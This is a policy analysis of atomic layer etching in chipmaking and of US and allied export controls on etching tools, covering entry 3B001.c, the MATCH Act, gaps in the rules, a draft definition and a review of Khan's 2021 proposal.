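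| Self-aligned contacts at 10 nm and below | Preferred, with some form of cyclic etching probably required | Quasi-ALE |
| Gates over fins | Preferred | Continuous etching for longer |
| Gate-all-around transistors | Preferred for some steps | Precise conventional etching, selective etching |
| Deep holes in flash memory | Impractical | Cryogenic or conventional deep etching |
| Thinning and recessing films in memory | Preferred, and possibly required in future 3D designs | Wet or vapour etching |

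The etches in multi-patterning need different kinds of precision. Removing the printed lines takes good selectivity but little control of depth. The etch that forms the thin walls beside them, called spacers, needs more care because the width of the walls sets the width of the finished lines. If the etch removes 1 nm too much from the width of a 20 nm wall, the finished line is 5% too narrow.

A second round repeats most of these etches, and the errors accumulate. Pan, a Lam executive, points out that the more steps there are, the less variation a fab can allow in each. If a fab can tolerate a total random error of 2 nm, four steps with equal, independent errors can contribute 1 nm each (2 ÷ √4), while sixteen can contribute only 0.5 nm each.

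ALE reduces that variation, but multi-patterning alone doesn't require it, since fabs were making spacers before ALE reached production. Lee, Ra and Bai report that ALE also produces straighter vertical walls when patterning the soft insulating material between a chip's wires.

**Self-aligned contacts.** A contact is a metal plug that connects a transistor to the wiring above. It must sit beside the gate without touching it, but on a small transistor the scanner can't place the hole for it accurately enough. Fabs therefore wrap the gate in silicon nitride and etch the hole through the surrounding silicon dioxide. If the hole is slightly off target, the nitride stops the etch. The weak point is the corner of the nitride, which is less than 10 nm thick according to a Tokyo Electron abstract in the programme of AVS, a scientific society. If the plasma breaks through the corner, the contact touches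 the gate and ruins the transistor.

Self-aligned contacts are the best case for ALE in logic chips. Lam Research (2016) claimed that conventional methods no longer gave enough control for these contacts, and reported that a chipmaker had adopted its new process for mass production of logic. But *Atomic Layer Etching of Silicon Dioxide to Enable Self-aligned Contact Integration* (Finch, Singh and Hudson, 2015) notes that self-aligned contacts date back to the 22 nm node. Fabs made them without production ALE for several years, though they became harder to make from 10 nm onwards.

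Even there, strict ALE isn't the only option. The usual gases for etching silicon dioxide contain carbon and fluorine and leave a thin polymer film that takes part in the reaction. According to the Tokyo Electron abstract, this chemistry isn't self-limiting the way chlorine is on silicon, but alternating deposition and etching still preserves the nitride corner. At the ALD/ALE 2018 conference, another Tokyo Electron team presented a "quasi-ALE" process for the same contacts. Such processes control the thickness of the reacted layer by timing rather than by waiting for the reaction to stop. Slides from IBM (2016) describe a version that keeps the plasma on throughout, which saves time but gives up true self-limitation.

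Since the 22 nm node, logic chips have used transistors with thin upright fins and a gate draped over them. When a fab etches the gate, silicon tends to remain in the corners where the gate and fin meet. Removing it takes extra etching, which exposes everything else to damage. Huard and colleagues simulated this etch using the particles a conventional etching tool would produce. Their atomic layer etching (ALE) process was far from ideal, but it cleared the corners with much less extra etching than a continuous process. This suggests that ALE is better for this step but doesn't show that chipmakers need it, since the result comes from a simulation of one structure and earlier fin transistors reached mass production without ALE.

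A gate-all-around transistor starts as a stack of alternating silicon and silicon-germanium sheets. The fab cuts deep trenches through the stack, and if the trench walls lean, the upper and lower sheets end up with different lengths. Applied Materials (2026) sells a conductor etcher for this job and claims it controls the trench profile to within angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre. The company also sells a machine that filters out damaging ions and smooths the finished sheets with radicals. Toolmakers offer several ways to get near-atomic control, and a fab that lost access to ALE would consider the others first.

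Flash memory stacks its cells in layers and connects them through holes several micrometres deep. ALE is far too slow to etch these holes. At 0.70 nm per cycle, a hole 5 micrometres deep would take about 7,100 cycles, or nearly 20 hours.

Memory makers have more use for thermal ALE. EMD lists thinning the insulating film in DRAM and trimming excess material inside 3D memory, where the etch has to work sideways on surfaces that ions can't reach. Wet etching struggles to get into very narrow spaces. Fischer and colleagues expect thermal ALE to help make chips that aren't yet in mass production, including devices whose current runs along vertical walls. If DRAM makers begin to stack cells as flash makers do, they may have no good alternative to it.

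### Cryogenic etching and selective removal

Cryogenic etching can make the deep, narrow holes that ALE can't. Lam Research (2017) estimated that in a hole more than 40 times as deep as it is wide, radicals can fail to reach the bottom, and that beyond 50 times, half of the ions may not reach it either. When that happens, holes bow, twist or stop short.

Reactive gases stick to surfaces on a very cold wafer that they would leave at room temperature, so more gas is available at the bottom of the hole. The cold also slows the unwanted reactions that widen the hole. SEMI says Lam's third-generation system etches faster, produces straighter holes and uses 40% less energy per wafer than conventional etching. The process etches continuously through micrometres of material, whereas ALE removes a fraction of a nanometre at a time.

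ALE can also use a cold wafer, so low temperature alone doesn't distinguish the two. Lam's patent describes an ALE process for tantalum, a metal used around chip wiring, that cools the wafer to between about −20 °C and 0 °C. At 60 °C, chlorine would etch the tantalum without argon, so the first step would not stop on its own.

People also confuse ALE with the selective removal of silicon-germanium, which turns the stack in a gate-all-around transistor into separate sheets. A gas or plasma etches away all the silicon-germanium from the sides, leaving the silicon sheets suspended so that the gate can surround them. The reaction can run continuously and ends when the silicon-germanium is gone, because the chemistry barely affects silicon. If the etch has to travel 20 nm sideways and removes silicon-germanium 100 times faster than silicon, the sheets lose at most 0.2 nm from each exposed face.

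Selective removal is a separate product category. Applied Materials (2026) also sells a machine that selectively removes molybdenum to separate the wiring layers in flash memory. The category overlaps with ALE, however, because a cyclic process can also be highly selective, and Lam's patent includes silicon-germanium among the materials its ALE method can etch.

### A process more than a machine

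The toolmakers' own papers show that directional ALE is often a way of running a plasma etcher. Kanarik and colleagues developed their silicon process on a commercial plasma reactor. Lam Research (2014) added ALE to its Kiyo F conductor etcher, and Lam Research (2016) added it to its Flex dielectric etchers, using a technique for pulsing the plasma. Both product lines also do ordinary etching. *Applying sputtering theory to directional atomic layer etching*, by Berry, Kanarik and colleagues at Lam, dates the arrival of this kind of ALE in manufacturing to 10 nm logic.

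Researchers elsewhere have also adapted existing machines. In *Study of synergy phenomena for atomic layer etching*, Kuzmenko, Miakonkikh and Rudenko (2019) worked out ways to use ALE on aluminium and hafnium oxides in a conventional plasma etcher. Doing this in a laboratory is much easier than doing it in production, where the process has to be fast and etch every wafer to the same depth for months.

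The hardware still matters, because a good ALE process needs valves that switch gases quickly, a power supply that holds ion energy within a few volts, and a chamber that clears leftover chlorine between steps. A machine without these might take a minute to finish a cycle that takes a better one ten seconds. But pulsing and precise ion energy also improve ordinary etching, so a fab has reasons to buy machines with these features even if it never runs a true ALE cycle.

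Thermal ALE is somewhat easier to define by its hardware, because it needs particular gases and a heated wafer and can work without a plasma. For directional ALE, "ALE tool" could mean a machine sold with an ALE recipe, a machine whose hardware could run one, or a machine that a fab actually uses for ALE. The same model of machine could run continuous etching in one fab and ALE in another, with only the software recipe changed.

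## What the rules on etching tools cover and how they could be widened

US export law already mentions atomic layer etching (ALE), but the list entry for etching tools, 3B001.c, controls machines based on their hardware and the results they produce, not simply on whether they can run the process. The United States added this entry in October 2023, seven years after it deleted an earlier control on plasma etchers because China could make its own.

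### The first control and its removal

The earlier control covered plasma etchers that cut mainly downwards. A machine needed a licence for China if its maker had designed or optimised it for features of 65 nm or less and it etched evenly across the wafer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) gives the limit on variation as 10% at three standard deviations, excluding the outer 2 mm of the wafer. In a 50 nm etch, nearly every point would be within 5 nm of the average depth.

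In July 2014 the trade association SEMI claimed that Chinese companies already made comparable machines. The Bureau gave the public 15 days to submit model names, production figures and test results. Officials also visited a Chinese toolmaker and a foundry that used a Chinese etcher. The determination in the Federal Register (2015) found that China could get enough machines of comparable quality from a Chinese source, so the control "would be ineffective in achieving its purpose".

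SEMI's members had sales at stake, but the Bureau did its own check of the claim. The published finding includes no test results or production figures, however, so outsiders can't judge how close the Chinese machines came to American ones. It also concerned 65 nm features, so it is weak evidence of whether China could supply the etchers that fabs now use for gate-all-around transistors.

The United States removed the control in two steps. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the etchers eligible for an exception that let exporters ship to civilian buyers without an individual licence. In December 2015 the Wassenaar members agreed to delete the item, and the Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements*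 (2016) took it off the US list on 20 September 2016. The Bureau's later rules date the decontrol to 2015, so a study of this episode should record both years.

For the next seven years, entry 3B001 had no paragraph on etching. The list entry added in October 2022 covered only deposition tools. An etcher could still need a licence because of who was buying it, as SMIC's purchases did from 2020, or because it was going to an advanced-node fab, a rule that began in October 2022.

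### The current entry

The Bureau of Industry and Security restored controls on etching equipment in the rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. The Bureau argued that "atomically precise" etching equipment was available only from members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which does not include China. The table gives the thresholds from that rule.

| Paragraph | Type of etching | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
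| c.1.a | Dry, in all directions | Removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon |
| c.1.b | Dry, directional, in insulating materials | Can make features under 100 nm wide at the top and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide; has pulsed power and fast gas valves |
| c.1.c | Dry, directional, in any material | Has pulsed power, fast gas valves and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements |
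| c.2 | Wet | Removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon |

The power condition is "at least one pulsed RF output", meaning a radio-frequency supply that can rapidly switch the plasma or the wafer's voltage on and off. A valve counts as fast if it has a "switching time less than 300 milliseconds". The wafer holder, called an electrostatic chuck, grips the wafer with electric charge. Its separate heating elements correct small temperature differences so that the wafer etches more evenly.

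Paragraphs c.1.a and c.2 target the selective removal that frees the silicon sheets in a gate-all-around transistor. The criteria in c.1.b fit the etching of deep holes in flash memory, so they probably cover many cryogenic etchers even though the entry doesn't mention temperature. Most directional ALE tools would have to meet c.1.c to be covered.

A note to c.1.c says that the paragraph includes plasma atomic layer etching and "quasi-atomic layer etching". The paragraph covers a machine that runs those processes only if it has all three hardware features. The note only confirms that etching in cycles doesn't exempt such a machine. The Bureau's explanation of the rule attaches this note to c.1.b, but the regulation attaches it to c.1.c.

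The entry applies to equipment "designed or modified" for the listed kinds of etching, which is narrower than the "capable of" wording in the 2022 deposition controls. It also covers specially designed components, so a fab can't avoid it by ordering a controlled etcher in pieces.

Like other numerical limits, the selectivity threshold can separate machines that are almost equally useful. In the earlier example of a 20 nm sideways etch, a machine with 100:1 selectivity removes up to 0.2 nm of silicon from each face and is controlled, while a machine with 90:1 selectivity removes 0.22 nm and is not. The limit is also well below the best selectivity the industry claims. Semiconductor Engineering's *highly selective etch rolls out for next gen chips* quotes a definition of extreme selectivity as over 1,000:1, though not specifically for silicon-germanium.

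### Which atomic layer etching tools fall inside

A top-of-the-range plasma etcher for making logic chips probably falls under c.1.c, whether or not the fab runs ALE on it.

The same etcher with 16 heating elements would fall outside c.1.c. It would still be controlled under c.1.b if it could make very deep features in insulating materials, but most uses of ALE involve shallow features. A fab that accepted slightly less even etching could then buy a machine that runs the same ALE recipe.

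A supplier could also avoid the controls by using slower valves. An ALE cycle changes gases about four times, so valves that take 500 milliseconds to switch instead of 300 would add 0.8 seconds to a ten-second cycle. The 72-cycle silicon etch described earlier would take 13 minutes instead of 12. The supplier could probably still sell such a machine to a customer that had no alternative.

Thermal ALE is the largest gap in the rules. Thermal ALE tools etch in all directions, so only paragraph c.1.a could apply to them, and only if the tool removes silicon-germanium selectively. None of the four paragraphs covers a thermal ALE tool that thins aluminium oxide in a memory chip.

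The end-use rules still restrict shipments of tools that fall outside 3B001.c. Since December 2024, these tools may also fall under entry 3B993, which covers a wider range of tools bound for the specially marked organisations on the Entity List.

### Allied lists

The December 2024 rules largely exempt exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other listed partners, so whether China can buy an equivalent etcher there depends on those countries' own export control lists.

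The most important ally is Japan, home to Tokyo Electron. Japan added 23 kinds of tool to its export controls in July 2023. Three are etching machines, and the American paragraphs written three months later closely resemble Japan's entries for them. Japan requires licences for all destinations, with simpler procedures for friendly countries, and doesn't name China as the target. Even with similar lists, two allies can produce different results if one approves more licences.

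The Dutch list of September 2023 covered lithography and deposition but not etching, which reflects what Dutch companies make. The European Union (EU) added some etching equipment to its common list in an update that took effect in November 2025. Britain's additions of April 2024 mainly covered quantum technology, electronics that work at very low temperatures and know-how for gate-all-around transistors. Britain is relevant to ALE because the British company Oxford Instruments sells ALE machines for research and specialised chips.

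Because the allied lists share much of their wording, they have the same gaps. If they all cover only tools that use a plasma or a multi-zone chuck, thermal ALE tools can fall outside every list. Adding a new paragraph to the US list alone would then shift sales to Japanese suppliers unless Japan made the same change.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the House and Senate in early April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill contains two kinds of restriction. One bans exports of listed equipment to anyone in China. The original bill listed DUV immersion scanners and cryogenic etching tools, but an amendment soon removed the etching tools, leaving the scanners as the only item banned country-wide.

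The other restriction applies to named companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It covers all their fabs, subsidiaries and affiliates, as well as spare parts, repairs and technical support for machines already installed. The bill would affect ALE tools through this restriction, because an etcher bound for SMIC would be restricted even if it had none of the features in 3B001.c.

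Accounts of the bill differ on which chipmakers it covers and whether officials could approve any licences. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which describes the version that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, names only SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, plus any advanced-node fab in China. Tom's Hardware describes a presumption of denial, which leaves officials some room to approve a licence. Analysts at the broker Bernstein, cited in Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*, read the original bill as requiring officials to refuse every licence without individual review. They thought it could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its current level.

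The bill would also write the core of the existing tool controls, including those on etchers, into statute. According to ChinaTalk, no later administration could then relax them without Congress. This would prevent an administration from trading the controls away in negotiations, as happened with the Affiliates Rule, and make it harder to repeat the decontrol of 2015–16 if Chinese toolmakers caught up.

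#### Servicing

Servicing is the largest difference between American and allied practice. American toolmakers may not service equipment at advanced-node fabs in China without a licence, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service equipment there, including tools they could no longer sell there. The MATCH Act would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to end this.

A servicing ban could affect an etcher faster than a ban on new machines, because plasma erodes the parts around the wafer and fabs have to replace them regularly. The effect would depend on the part, since a Chinese supplier can copy a simple ring of silicon or quartz more easily than a chuck with dozens of heating elements or a power supply that holds ion energy within a few volts. A fab that could not get the more complex parts might keep the machine running but lose the precision that ALE needs.

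#### The deadline for allies

Officials would have 60 days after enactment to identify the equipment and facilities covered. The Commerce Department would have 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with allies, after which the United States would extend its foreign direct product rule to their exports. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the 150 days would end on 19 May 2027, or on 18 July if they began only after the first 60. Chinese fabs would therefore have five to seven months to stockpile, less than the eleven months between the American rule of October 2022 and the Dutch one.

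Such a deadline raises an old dispute over who controls exports from the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and in September 2024 it took over the licensing of two older immersion scanners that had previously needed American approval. The EU has long objected to American laws that bind European companies outside the United States, and since 1996 it has barred companies from obeying some of them, though not the chip controls. Under the bill, if the Dutch government did not adopt the American list, the United States would apply it anyway.

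Beijing also objected in July, when members of Congress moved to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed in early December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill or released its final text, so the wording on named companies, servicing and etching tools could still change.

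### Four ways to write a wider control

Governments could extend the controls on ALE by naming the process, describing the machine, restricting the buyer or banning sales to a whole country.

A rule could define the controlled tools by process, covering any machine sold for atomic layer etching (ALE). It would be short and would include thermal ALE. But a supplier could try to avoid the rule by calling the same process "pulsed" or "cyclic" etching, or by selling the machine without an ALE recipe. The rule would also cover research tools. Samco, a Japanese toolmaker, sells two ALE models for research and production and promotes them for gallium nitride devices.

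Entry 3B001.c mostly defines controlled tools by their machine features. An engineer can check a valve or count heating elements from a specification sheet without knowing what the buyer plans to do. However, suppliers can design around the numerical limits, and the limits become outdated. A 65 nm limit described advanced etching when the old control was written, but by 2014 it also covered a Chinese product.

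A control based on the **buyer or fab** covers every machine a fab might use for ALE, including ordinary etchers, and leaves sales to other customers alone. It requires the seller to know what the fab makes. Under the Bureau's 2023 rule, an exporter that doesn't know whether a Chinese fab makes advanced chips needs a licence to sell it a listed chipmaking tool. A signed statement from the buyer helps but doesn't settle the question, and a seller that deliberately avoids finding out breaks the rule.

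A countrywide ban on sales of etching tools to China would be the easiest option to enforce, because customs officers would need to identify only the machine and its destination. It would also prevent transfers between Chinese fabs. But it would cut off fabs that make old-node chips and foreign-owned fabs in China, and officials would still have to define which machines it covers.

The MATCH Act combines a country-wide ban on scanners, which are easy to identify, with company-wide restrictions on everything else. That division makes sense for ALE tools, which are hard to tell apart from other etchers, because a company-wide rule doesn't have to define ALE.

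### A draft definition and its test

If officials did want to list ALE tools, a definition could start from what makes the process distinctive, which is that each step stops by itself. An ALE tool would be a machine for 300 mm wafers that does all of the following with any recipe its supplier has provided, tested or agreed to support:

- It switches automatically between at least two gas or plasma conditions in a repeated cycle.
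- It removes no more than 2 nm of material per cycle.
- Its removal per cycle rises by less than 30% if either step lasts twice as long.

The 30% limit is based on figures in Lam's patent. Silicon loses 0.70 nm per cycle, including 0.04 nm from the argon step alone. If making that step twice as long doubled the 0.04 nm, total removal would rise by about 6%. On the same assumption, removal would rise by 20% for silicon dioxide and 25% for germanium, so a stricter limit of 20% would exclude two of the patent's six materials. In ordinary continuous etching, doubling the time roughly doubles the depth.

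The definition has no speed requirement, because a supplier could deliver a slow recipe and let the customer shorten it later. It also doesn't require a plasma, so it covers thermal ALE. The table compares the definition with the 2023 entry and with a rule that covers any machine sold for ALE.

| Machine | Entry 3B001.c (2023) | Any machine sold for ALE | Draft definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced etcher with an ALE recipe and 20 heating elements | Caught | Caught | Caught |
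| Same machine with 16 heating elements | Usually missed | Caught | Caught |
| Same machine with 20 heating elements but no ALE recipe | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Thermal ALE tool for aluminium oxide | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Quasi-ALE tool for self-aligned contacts | Caught if it has the three features | Depends on the name | Probably missed |
| ALE tool for gallium nitride on small wafers | Probably missed | Caught | Missed |
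| Deep silicon etcher for sensors | Usually missed | Missed | Missed |

The last row tests whether the draft would catch tools it shouldn't. Makers of motion sensors and similar devices often use the Bosch process, which alternates between etching silicon and coating the walls of the hole. Samco's *Part 3* (2024) lists fast gas switching and control of the radio-frequency power among the equipment advances behind the process. A rule that dropped the heating elements from c.1.c and kept the other two features could therefore catch Bosch etchers that have little to do with advanced chips. The draft leaves out Bosch etchers because each cycle removes far more than 2 nm and doesn't stop by itself.

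The 300 mm requirement exempts most tools for etching gallium nitride, which protects university laboratories and makers of phone chargers. But gallium nitride transistors also go into military radar, one of the uses the Bureau cited for the old etching control. The exemption may be a mistake if the controls are meant to limit military electronics in general, rather than only AI chips.

The failure in the quasi-ALE row is more serious, because self-aligned contacts are the best case for ALE in logic chips. Officials could drop the third test to cover these tools, but then almost any modern etcher that can switch gases and etch slowly would meet the definition.

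A supplier could also ship a machine without an ALE recipe and leave the customer to write one. Existing controls on software and technical know-how are tied to the equipment in 3B001.c, so officials would need a separate control on ALE recipes for other machines. That control would stop the supplier's engineers from helping, but a fab's own engineers could still write the recipes.

Officials could instead base the rule on hardware, for example by controlling any machine that can hold ion energy within 5 electronvolts and change gases in under a second. Suppliers' descriptions suggest that this would cover a large part of the market for advanced etchers. Applied Materials' *Centris® Sym3® Etch* describes a general-purpose machine that synchronises plasma pulses and controls the process to within a few atomic layers. A complete control on atomic layer etching hardware would therefore amount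 to a control on advanced plasma etchers, and its benefits and drawbacks should be judged on that basis.

A workable compromise is to use the draft definition for thermal ALE, which uses distinctive equipment, and to restrict directional etchers according to who is buying them. Officials could also lower the number of heating elements in c.1.c, after checking with toolmakers which machines for older chips the change would bring under the rule.

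### Tools that move after the sale

A control based on who buys a tool fails if the tool is later moved. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports lawmakers' concern that the named companies buy equipment for older fabs and later move it to advanced ones. Etchers are well suited to such transfers because the same machine works at many nodes and is smaller and easier to reinstall than a scanner.

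US rules already treat some of these moves as a new transaction. Under the December 2024 text in the Federal Register (2024), a transfer within a country means a change in the tool's end use or end user. Moving a tool from a 28 nm line to a 7 nm line changes its end use, so it can require a licence even within the same company. A move from a warehouse to the fab that ordered the tool is not a transfer.

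The rules are less clear on machines from allied countries. The exemption for Japan and other partners covers exports and re-exports but does not mention transfers inside China. A Japanese etcher that meets 3B001.c might therefore be sold to a Chinese fab without an American licence but need one for resale to another, and neither fab would have much reason to apply for it.

#### Affiliates

A listed company can also place the order through an affiliate. The suspended Affiliates Rule would cover a new fab if listed companies together held at least 50% of it, for example two with 25% each. It would not cover a fab held 49% by a listed company and 51% by an unlisted provincial investment fund, even if the listed company supplied all the engineers and bought all the chips.

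The MATCH Act would automatically cover affiliates of the named companies, including subsidiaries created after it passed. How well this worked would depend on how the final text defined an affiliate. An ownership test alone would miss the 49% fab. A control test would cover it, but sellers would have to investigate more.

#### Inspection

Officials can check a tool's serial number and location against the licence during a visit. To tell whether the fab uses an etcher for ALE, they would need the recipes and the machine's operating records, which the fab could edit or withhold. It would therefore be almost impossible to verify compliance with a control that permitted ordinary etching but banned ALE on the same machine.

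Since visits need Beijing's permission, the Bureau relies partly on other safeguards. Besides the toolmakers' on-site staff, it pointed in 2023 to licence conditions and to import certificates that the Chinese government issues for certain licences. A complete servicing ban would deprive the fab of skilled help, but it would also remove the on-site staff, who are the people most likely to notice if a machine is moved.

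Regulators could keep some of that information by allowing servicing only at fabs that make old-node chips, on condition that the toolmaker reports each machine's location at every visit. If the customer refused a visit or couldn't show that a machine was still there, the toolmaker would have to stop supplying parts for all its machines at that site. This would work best for etchers that need frequent parts from abroad, and would do little once Chinese suppliers could provide the same parts.

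## The arguments for and against wider controls on atomic layer etching tools

Khan (2021) proposed controls on atomic layer etching (ALE) tools in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, almost three years before the United States introduced its current rule on etching. When CSET published his policy brief in January 2021, no entry on the US export control list covered etching, and Chinese fabs could still buy ASML's immersion scanners. Governments have since adopted much of what he proposed, so we can compare his forecasts with what happened.

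### The 2021 proposal

Khan wanted China to keep importing its advanced chips. The countries that make them could then refuse to sell to the Chinese military and to human-rights violators, while supplying civilian buyers. To slow the construction of advanced Chinese fabs, he looked for inputs that only the United States and its allies could supply, and set out three ways to restrict chipmaking tools:

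- The Netherlands and Japan restrict EUV and immersion scanners.
- If the Netherlands refuses, other countries restrict tools outside lithography. The United States, Japan and the United Kingdom would cover ALE tools, and similar groups would cover advanced ion implanters and inspection tools.
- All these countries act together and restrict all these tools.

Restricting only lithography would be simplest, because each type of scanner serves a known range of nodes, and a fab that can't get scanners has no reason to buy the other machines for the same production line. But Khan saw two advantages in covering other tools. First, the United States would give up some of its own sales, which would make it easier to ask the Dutch and Japanese to give up theirs. Second, if the controls covered only scanners, China could concentrate its subsidies on making its own and, if it succeeded, import everything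 else.

His conditions were that officials should normally refuse licences, every producing country should take part, and the controls should cover only items that China can't make itself. The last condition matters most for ALE, since Chinese toolmakers are better at etching than at most other chipmaking steps.

Khan also compared four thresholds, each covering fabs at or below a given node.

| Threshold | What fabs in this range need | Projected Chinese tool spending affected, 2021 | Cost of chips just outside the range, compared with 5 nm chips | Khan's assessment |
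|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Mostly immersion scanners | $9.6 billion | 25 times | Moderately effective, since China already had many such fabs |
| 28 nm | Immersion scanners and tools for new transistor materials | $7.5 billion | 13 times | Highly effective, at least in the near term |
| 16 nm | Tools for fin transistors | $1.1 billion | 5 times | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
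| 5 nm | EUV scanners | None | Less than twice | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps too narrow |

He thought 28 nm and 16 nm were the most sustainable thresholds. For ALE, 16 nm fits better. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a companion report, describes ALE as important for the smallest features below 10 nm, so a 28 nm threshold would mostly add fabs that have little use for it.

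Khan warned that controls outside lithography would be more complex, because many of these tools serve several nodes, and might not work for as long, because these were the tools China had the best prospects of making itself. To handle the complexity, he proposed licensing by destination, with officials refusing sales to fabs at 16 nm and below and approving sales to older ones. To stop companies from moving tools to advanced fabs, officials could refuse every sale to a company that owned an advanced fab until it sold that fab, or require inspections.

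### How the forecasts turned out

The Netherlands restricted immersion scanners in 2023, so nobody needed the fallback plan. Policy since then has been closest to Khan's combined option, with controls on some etching tools.

Khan's most doubtful claim was that there was "no precedent for diverting chipmaking equipment in China", for which he cited a 2020 CSIS article. He reasoned that the machines are large, delicate and usually installed with the toolmaker's help. Public evidence of diversion since then is mostly indirect, such as lawmakers' suspicions about companies with both old and advanced fabs. But a fab with a wafer bridge can use a tool for advanced chips without moving it. Khan also mentions a precedent outside China in an endnote. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent $2 billion between the early 1970s and 1986 to acquire more than 3,000 Western chipmaking machines, enough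 for 24 fabs.

Khan expected China's advanced capacity to freeze or even shrink under the controls. Instead, SMIC advanced from 14 nm to 7 nm and is still expanding. SMIC's progress isn't a fair test of his proposal, because the United States continued to license tools for SMIC after listing it, and the allied rules came late enough for Chinese fabs to stockpile.

He also suggested that China might balk at developing every restricted tool at once and import chips instead, and the insurance argument depended partly on this. But China has kept trying to develop its own tools. Its toolmakers' share of domestic spending has nearly tripled since 2021, and the third phase of the state chip fund should invest over $47 billion, with equipment likely to remain a priority, according to CSET.

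Khan was more accurate about lithography. CSET estimated in 2021 that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV scanners and might never succeed, and that estimate still stands. China has been slow to produce even simpler scanners. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), its main scanner maker, planned to introduce a 28 nm immersion machine around 2021–22. In April 2024, *How Washington Can Save its Semiconductor Controls on China* (Noon, 2024) still described the machine as something SMEE hoped to reveal soon.

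Khan identified gallium and rare earths as materials China could restrict in retaliation, but considered the gallium risk only moderate because other countries could increase production. China has since restricted both and used its control over mineral supplies to bargain over export controls.

### What etching adds to a lithography ban

The first argument for wider controls is that multi-patterning adds etching steps, which increases the damage a worse etcher does. If a substitute machine ruins an extra 0.5% of chips on each pass, about 82% of the chips that would otherwise have worked still work after 40 passes (0.995 to the power of 40), and about 74% after 60.

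In *2026年度半导体设备行业策略*, a Chinese broker's report on toolmakers, 周 and 李 (2026) expect gate-all-around transistors and taller memory stacks to add to demand because they require better etching, including ALE. They rank etching and deposition among the three largest categories of spending on wafer-processing tools, and say that the share spent on them grows at more advanced nodes. Brokers have an interest in optimistic forecasts. 周 and 李 also use "ALE" to mean highly selective etching, which is a different property, so their forecast is better evidence of a growing need for advanced etchers than for ALE itself.

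The best suppliers are also concentrated in a few countries. American and Japanese companies had 88% of the world market for dry etching tools in 2024. British participation may matter less for advanced chips than Khan's list suggests. A Chinese sales listing, *牛津Oxford原子层刻蚀机 PlasmaPro 100 ALE*, shows that an ALE machine from Britain's Oxford Instruments takes wafers of up to 200 mm, while advanced fabs use 300 mm wafers. Smaller companies such as Samco and Corial, in *Atomic Layer Etching (ALE)*, also promote the technique. A rule that covered research tools would need cooperation from more suppliers than one limited to machines for advanced production.

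The insurance argument is weaker than it first appears. Suppose China has a 30% chance of developing good immersion and EUV scanners within ten years. If it also has a 30% chance of matching foreign etching tools, and the two are independent, its chance of doing both is 9%. But if its chance in etching is 80%, its chance of doing both is 24%, so the etching control reduces the risk by only 6 points. The two are unlikely to be independent, because a China that had mastered EUV would probably have mastered etching too. In that case, the control would reduce the risk even less.

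If China's best prospects are outside lithography, as Khan's caveat suggests, China will probably overcome the etching barrier before the lithography barrier. The etching barrier could still make each 7 nm chip more expensive in the meantime, but that benefit is separate from protection against a lithography breakthrough.

The evidence better supports his argument about sharing the burden. The United States restricted its own tools in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands announced new rules the next year. This order fits his prediction, though American pressure may have influenced the two countries more than the United States' willingness to restrict its own tools.

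### What Chinese companies can supply

Khan, Mann and Peterson reported in 2021 that China had not yet developed an ALE tool, but they thought AMEC was probably trying to build one. AMEC was already a serious competitor in ordinary etching. TSMC, which could buy from anyone, used AMEC's machines at 7 nm and 5 nm, though not for the finest features.

AMEC's chairman, Gerald Yin, announced in August 2026 that the company's etching and thin-film technologies had reached "atomic-level precision", according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). He also said that AMEC had developed 26 plasma etching systems and that more than 8,800 of its process chambers were in use on over 220 production lines. Atomic-level precision does not necessarily mean atomic layer etching, because a machine can be precise to within a few atoms without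 running self-limiting steps. Applied Materials makes similar claims for an ordinary etcher. AMEC's new "atomic layer" tool for molybdenum, described by TrendForce, deposits material rather than etching it.

Directional ALE can be a recipe on a general etcher, so the lack of a Chinese product named "ALE" doesn't show that China lacks the process. Chinese toolmakers can probably run some form of it, but it is much less certain that they can run it fast and consistently enough for mass production.

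Claims about what Chinese tools could do don't predict sales well. Noon cites the head of a leading Chinese toolmaker, who claimed that domestic machines could replace 80% of China's imported chipmaking equipment by the end of 2024. In 2025, Chinese suppliers had only about 23% of spending.

Reports of fab adoption give stronger evidence about etching in general:

- SMIC has bought at least 800 machines from AMEC, its founder Zhang Rujing told Chinese state television in an interview that TrendForce summarised.
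- AMEC's etchers for deep, narrow holes are reportedly shipping in volume to advanced Chinese memory fabs, according to TrendForce.
- More than half of the equipment in one new memory fab may be Chinese, according to a Reuters report cited in TrendForce's *China Memory Expansion Lifts Domestic Equipment Suppliers* (2026).
- Hua Hong signed agreements with four Chinese toolmakers in October 2026 to speed up adoption of their machines, DIGITIMES reports. Agreements are plans, however, and not installations.

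None of these reports shows that a fab uses a Chinese machine for ALE, and etching deep holes in memory is a different process.

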